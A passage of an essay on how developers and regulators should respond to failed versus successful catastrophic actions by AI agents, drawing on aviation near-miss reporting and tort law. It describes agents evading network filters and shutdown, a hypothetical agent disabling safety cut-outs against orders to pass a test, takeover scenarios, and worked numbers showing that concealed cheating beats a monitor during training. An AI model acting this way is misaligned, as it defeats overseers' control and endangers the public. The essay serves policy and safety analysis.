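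Voluntary sharing works for a company that wants to learn from its failures and trusts the agencies with them. A company that has been careless but lucky has less reason to share, unless the law protects it from penalties when it does. Under the October practices, Nora's company could keep the log of its agent's search for passwords private, and the hospital's patients would have no way of knowing the log existed.

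## Should a thwarted catastrophe bring the same response as a real one?

When the people responsible for an AI agent discover that it tried to do something catastrophic and failed, they have to decide whether to restrict or withdraw the model, investigate, correct the model with further training, tell other people, repair any harm, or penalise the developer. Some of these decisions depend on how inclined the agent is to try again, some on how weak the safeguards were, and some on the damage. A thwarted catastrophe may therefore call for the same response as a real one in some respects but not in others.

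### Restricting and investigating the model

People restrict a model because of what it may do next. An attempt that failed by chance is usually as good evidence of this as one that succeeded, so both call for much the same restrictions.

A safeguard that worked is evidence of safety, which can be a reason to respond more mildly to a thwarted catastrophe. For example, a developer might reasonably keep an agent working behind a lock that has held against thousands of test attacks. But this reason does not apply when luck stopped the agent, as when an expired password stopped Nora's.

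A safeguard can also fail without causing much harm. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Contacting a chatbot is a minor offence, but the same shutdown might have failed during a much more serious one.

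People disagree about whether the incidents of 2026 revealed more about the models or about their developers. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* reports that AI safety researchers mostly see a failure to give models the right aims, while security specialists mostly see companies neglecting basic precautions. Every company that uses a model may need to restrict it if the model is the main problem, but the model may be safe enough elsewhere if the problem is one developer's precautions. The investigation has to determine which explanation is right, because the amount of damage doesn't settle it.

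Investigators need the same evidence after a thwarted catastrophe as after a real one. According to the National Law Review, the American practices of October 2026 recommend preserving the model's weights and environment, checking whether similar agents were involved, and having people verify the key facts. This is often easier after a thwarted action, because nobody has to investigate during an emergency. But ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a government workshop said incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. A developer that retrains the model before saving a copy may never find out why it acted as it did.

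Restarting the model also raises the same issues whether the catastrophe was thwarted or real. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that the organisation should first show that it has withdrawn the agent's access, inspected the affected systems, reproduced the failure where this is safe, and tested the new controls against a comparable challenge. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices leave the decision to resume to senior leaders, who should be satisfied with the remaining risk.

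### When nobody would be left to respond

Some harms are so bad that people must learn how to prevent them before the first one occurs. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 10 per cent chance of success. If the developer withdraws the agent after its first attempt, the chance of a success stays at 10 per cent. If the developer ignores failures and the agent makes up to ten attempts, the chance rises to about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A developer can restore a few lost files and do better next time, but if success means a catastrophe that nobody can undo, the developer can learn in time only from failed attempts.

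The extreme case is a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a takeover in which AI systems control what happens on Earth. Anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Nobody could then withdraw the model, retrain it or fine its developer. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be something like a coin flip if companies built AI as fast as they could, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion. The argument requires only that such a catastrophe is possible and that the failed action could have led to one, so it doesn't depend on his estimate.

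The argument also makes "the same response" a strange standard, because there might be no response at all to a completed takeover. A better standard is what people would wish they had done beforehand.

It is much harder to judge whether a particular failure could have led to catastrophe. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same path as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large exceptions. If every intrusion counted as a thwarted takeover, the argument would justify shutting down almost any model. The argument needs an estimate of how likely the action was to lead to disaster, like the scores that nuclear regulators give to near misses.

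### What the damage changes

The repair someone owes depends almost entirely on the damage done, which is why Owen owes help to his hospital that Nora does not owe to hers. Repair also comes first, because somebody has to treat the patients while their records are missing.

Who needs to be told about an incident depends partly on the damage. People whose systems an agent has entered need to know so that they can change their passwords and look for anything it left behind. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told Australia about the intrusion into the country's Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened. The October practices recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it used only to reach other systems. After a failed attempt there may be no victims to warn, but other companies using the same model still need the warning because a similar attempt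 might succeed there.

The strongest practical argument against treating every attempt as a disaster is that there are too many. Most of the tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in September had reportedly caused no real-world harm. If a company had 30,000 incidents and spent one working day on each, it would need about 130 people for a year. The few that mattered most would get no more attention than the rest, and staff who had seen thousands of trivial cases might miss the next serious one. Withdrawing a model each time would also disrupt the useful work people do with it. As with reporting duties, these are reasons to set aside trivial incidents but not every failed attempt.

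### What aviation learned about reporting

Heavy penalties for near misses could also discourage people from reporting them. *FAA History Lesson* (Brown, 2008) recounts that some American airlines set up anonymous schemes for reporting near misses, but these failed because pilots feared federal disciplinary action. The Civil Aeronautics Board then offered immunity. The *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) made a similar promise to pilots, controllers and others who reported near collisions to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could otherwise have punished them.

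The FAA ended that immunity in 1971 because it thought it had learned enough. Three years later a TWA jet flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. NASA (2021) traces the present reporting system to a case where pilots had told their own company about a safety problem but had no way to tell other airlines.

In 1975 the FAA set up a broader programme, again offering immunity, but it still failed. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this partly to distrust. Pilots and their organisations believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data from the earlier study, and were reluctant to confess to the agency that policed them. In 1976 the FAA therefore brought in NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, as an "honest broker".

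Under the original rules, a pilot had five days to send NASA a report or tell it that one was coming. NASA staff checked whether the report described a crime or an accident. If it did, they sent it to the Justice Department or the accident investigators with the pilot's name attached. Otherwise an analyst removed anything that could identify the pilot, sometimes after phoning for more details, and usually aimed to finish within three days. NASA did not look for breaches of the flying rules. If someone filed a report in time, the FAA generally waived discipline for everybody involved in the incident, so a pilot could describe a colleague's mistake without getting the colleague into trouble.

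The protection did not cover accidents or crimes. If a report described recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, the FAA could not use the report to punish anyone, but it could still act on evidence from elsewhere. Safety specialists now use the term "just culture" for policies like this, which tolerate honest mistakes but not recklessness or deliberate violations. That distinction depends on conduct, as a subjectivist would want.

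The exclusion of accidents, by contrast, depends on results. If two pilots made the same mistake, only the one who crashed would lose the protection. But this need not mean that he deserves worse treatment. Investigators will learn about a crash anyway, so they don't need to offer immunity for reporting it, whereas they may never hear about a near miss unless the pilot tells them.

The evidence that the system works is encouraging but not conclusive. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* records a rise from about 3,000 to 32,000 reports a year, though more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. In a 1979 evaluation, pilots and other aviation groups identified significant safety benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. The FAA's head tried to abolish the immunity that year because he thought it prevented proper enforcement, but he settled for a compromise after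 an outcry. Dyer's *Aviation Safety and Reporting System (ASRS) in Jeopardy* describes more recent rules, which protect only inadvertent violations that are not criminal. The pilot must report within ten days and can use the protection only once every five years.

The most useful lesson for AI may be that a regulator can forgive a near miss and still act on it. The 1975 programme left the FAA free to take any corrective action that safety required. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to fine developers who report a failed attack, while still requiring them to restrict the model. Failed attempts would then bring the same restrictions as successful ones but a lighter penalty, to encourage developers to report them.

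The comparison is also weaker because a pilot risks his own life and may lose his licence over a momentary mistake, whereas an AI developer is a company that may have saved money by being careless. Giving immunity to every company that reported an incident could let companies be reckless with little penalty. The "just culture" line suggests protecting employees who report and companies that took reasonable care, but not a company like Nora's if it sees the log and changes nothing.

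It also matters whether companies trust the recipient of their reports. The October practices invite companies to share near misses with NIST and the NSA. But the National Law Review expects the new definitions to shape lawsuits, and notes that the document doesn't cover legal privilege, which can keep some communications out of court. It advises companies to have lawyers direct their investigations where appropriate. A company that follows this advice may share less than one that trusts the recipient to protect it.

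Near misses can also mislead investigators about where disasters will happen. Brown (2007), in an earlier *FAA History Lesson*, quotes two official studies of 1968 showing that most hazardous near misses occurred in crowded skies near large airports with air traffic control. Most of that year's 38 collisions happened in uncrowded airspace at or near airports without it. A regulator that relied on near misses alone would have concentrated on the wrong airports. AI developers could make the same mistake, because they detect failed attempts mainly where their monitoring is good, and the worst attack may come from somewhere they don't monitor.

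### How correction can teach concealment

Developers correct a model by further training because it is prone to misbehave, so correction should not wait for harm. But ordinary training can itself depend on results. Hindustan Times' *The road to rogue AI, and the technical shortcut behind it* describes a common method in which a program checks only whether the model reached the right answer. If it did, training reinforces every step it took to get there, including any cheating, which then becomes more likely. Cheating that fails to produce the right answer gets no reward.

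The obvious correction is to add a monitor and penalise any cheating it detects. The difficulty is that a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating in a way that the monitor misses. Suppose honest work solves a hard task 30 per cent of the time and cheating solves it 90 per cent of the time. A solution earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and cheating that the monitor catches earns −1. If the monitor catches 80 per cent of open cheating but only 10 per cent of concealed cheating, the average scores are:

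- Honest work: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3
- Open cheating: (0.8 × −1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = −0.62
- Concealed cheating: (0.1 × −1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.71

Training will discourage open cheating, as the developer intended. But if the model ever tries concealed cheating, training will reinforce it more strongly than honest work. This can happen even if the model has no wish to deceive anyone, because cheating that gets past the monitor scores higher. If the model never happens to try concealment, the correction may work as hoped.

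A heavier penalty helps only up to a point. With a penalty of −10, concealed cheating would average −0.19 and honest work would score higher. But if the model found a method that the monitor caught only 1 per cent of the time, that method would average about 0.79. Christiano reports that penalising models for cheating sometimes leads them to cheat more cleverly, and thinks developers cannot yet rely on any of the available remedies.

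Training a model against misconduct can teach it concealment, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. This gives developers a reason not to train immediately against every attempt they detect. If a monitor flags nothing after such training, the model may have stopped misbehaving, or the monitor may no longer detect the misconduct. Developers can tell these apart more easily if they keep some monitors out of training and use them only to check the result.

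The October practices recommend "training-safe recovery", which means recovering from an incident during training without reinforcing the behaviour or making future misbehaviour harder to detect. For example, restarting from the latest copy of a model may preserve whatever it learned from a successful trick, so the developer may need an earlier copy. The practices also recommend replaying the incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it.

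### Weil's punitive damages

A penalty for the developer mainly addresses careless deployment and weak safeguards. Ordinary liability bases that penalty on the harm done, so it deters too little when the harm is more than the developer could pay for. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that this is true of AI's worst risks, because most of the expected harm lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate.

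Weil would make developers pay for these risks when a related but smaller harm occurs, through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill and sue. A court can compensate them for their injuries, but the injuries are also evidence that the developer released a system with dangerous aims. If releasing it created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would make the developer pay a millionth of the value of avoiding extinction, divided among the cases of related harm.

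The punitive award to each plaintiff is:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to compensate. CP is the plaintiff's compensable harm, and CT is the total expected compensable harm. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. EP is 1 if precautions that halved the expected injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would reduce that risk by only 10 per cent. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

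Suppose N is $800 million, CT is $20 million and a patient's injuries come to $5 million. If his injury has an average link to the catastrophic risk, the court would award him an extra $800 million × (5 / 20) × 1 = $200 million. If the link were half as strong as average, the extra award would be $100 million.

American law already allows courts to consider harm that might have happened. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a fraud that had cost the plaintiff $19,000. Stuart's law-review note explains that the award was justified by the harm the scheme could have done if it had succeeded. According to Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, the Court said a jury could award large punitive damages against a man who fires wildly into a crowd but, by chance, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses.

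But Weil's formula requires a compensable harm, such as the lost glasses. A plaintiff without one gets no punitive award, however close the catastrophe came. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, uses "near miss" for cases where a smaller, compensable harm did occur, which is narrower than the definition in the October practices. He acknowledges that his proposal will not work for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce such near misses. The code that a maintainer refused might not lead to a punitive award, unless he could recover something for the time he spent dealing with the false identities.

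Luck also affects how much a developer would pay. Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he also suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system has actually done. Suppose a system had a one-in-ten chance of injuring anybody, and the injuries would total $200 million. The expected compensable harm, CT, is $20 million. If the injuries occur and have an average link to the larger risk, the formula gives punitive damages of 800 × (200 / 20) = $8 billion. Developers would then pay the intended $800 million on average, but only if the unlucky ones can pay $8 billion. If juries instead divide by the $200 million actually suffered, the award is $800 million and the average falls to $80 million. Either way, equally careless developers pay a great deal or nothing, much as in Lewis's penal lottery.

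Under Weil's proposal, a developer faces the penalty only if someone is injured, but the amount depends largely on what the developer should have known. Weil wants juries to estimate the catastrophic risk from what a reasonable developer could have known when it trained or released the system, without raising the estimate because somebody was later injured.

A further weakness is that companies could try to eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophic risk, as Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. A developer might train its system never to deceive patients, for instance, while leaving it just as willing to seize control of a laboratory. To address this, Weil proposes giving heavy weight to how closely each injury is linked to the larger danger.

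The law needs something besides punitive damages to reach cases with no harm. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which Weil would also propose compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers would pay premiums before anyone was hurt, and insurers could raise them after a failed attempt. But insurers cannot cover losses too large for anyone to pay, so premiums would not reflect the risk of those losses. A regulator could address that risk by fining careless deployment directly, which would have the same advantages and difficulties as Shavell's act-based penalties.

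### One command, two endings

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to test its control software. One test keeps failing because an automatic cut-out switches off overheating transformers. The agent has orders not to change live equipment, but with a deadline approaching, it sends a command to disable the cut-out across the whole network. In one version, the command never arrives because a technician has unplugged a cable to replace it. In the other, the command arrives, transformers burn out during a cold spell, and two million people lose power for weeks.

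| Decision | The command never arrives | The command arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Stop the agent; pause the same model in similar jobs | The same |
| Investigate | Begin at once, with the evidence intact | Begin alongside the emergency work, perhaps with equipment and logs missing |
| Correct | Save a copy, then retrain and check with separate monitors | The same |
| Tell others | Warn the regulator and other companies using the model | Warn them, and explain the blackout to the public |
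| Repair | Almost nothing to do | Restore power, help the injured and compensate people |
| Penalise | Fine the developer if it was careless | Start from the same fine, but compensate victims first |

The unplugged cable is no reason to trust the agent or the network, so the company should respond as strictly in the first ending as in the second. Other electricity companies may need the warning more urgently in the first ending, because they haven't seen a blackout on the news and their own cables are probably connected. Before restarting any agent in this role, the company should repeat the test in a simulation with the cable plugged in.

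The developer's carelessness in releasing the agent is the same in both endings. If it promptly reported the failed command, a regulator might reduce the fine to encourage others to report, provided the developer had not been reckless. Suppose the blackout in the second ending does $60 billion of damage and the developer owns only $5 billion. Compensation will take everything it has, so any fine would leave less for the people who lost their heating. The regulator might therefore do better to waive the fine after the disaster, even though it would have imposed one if the cable had been unplugged.
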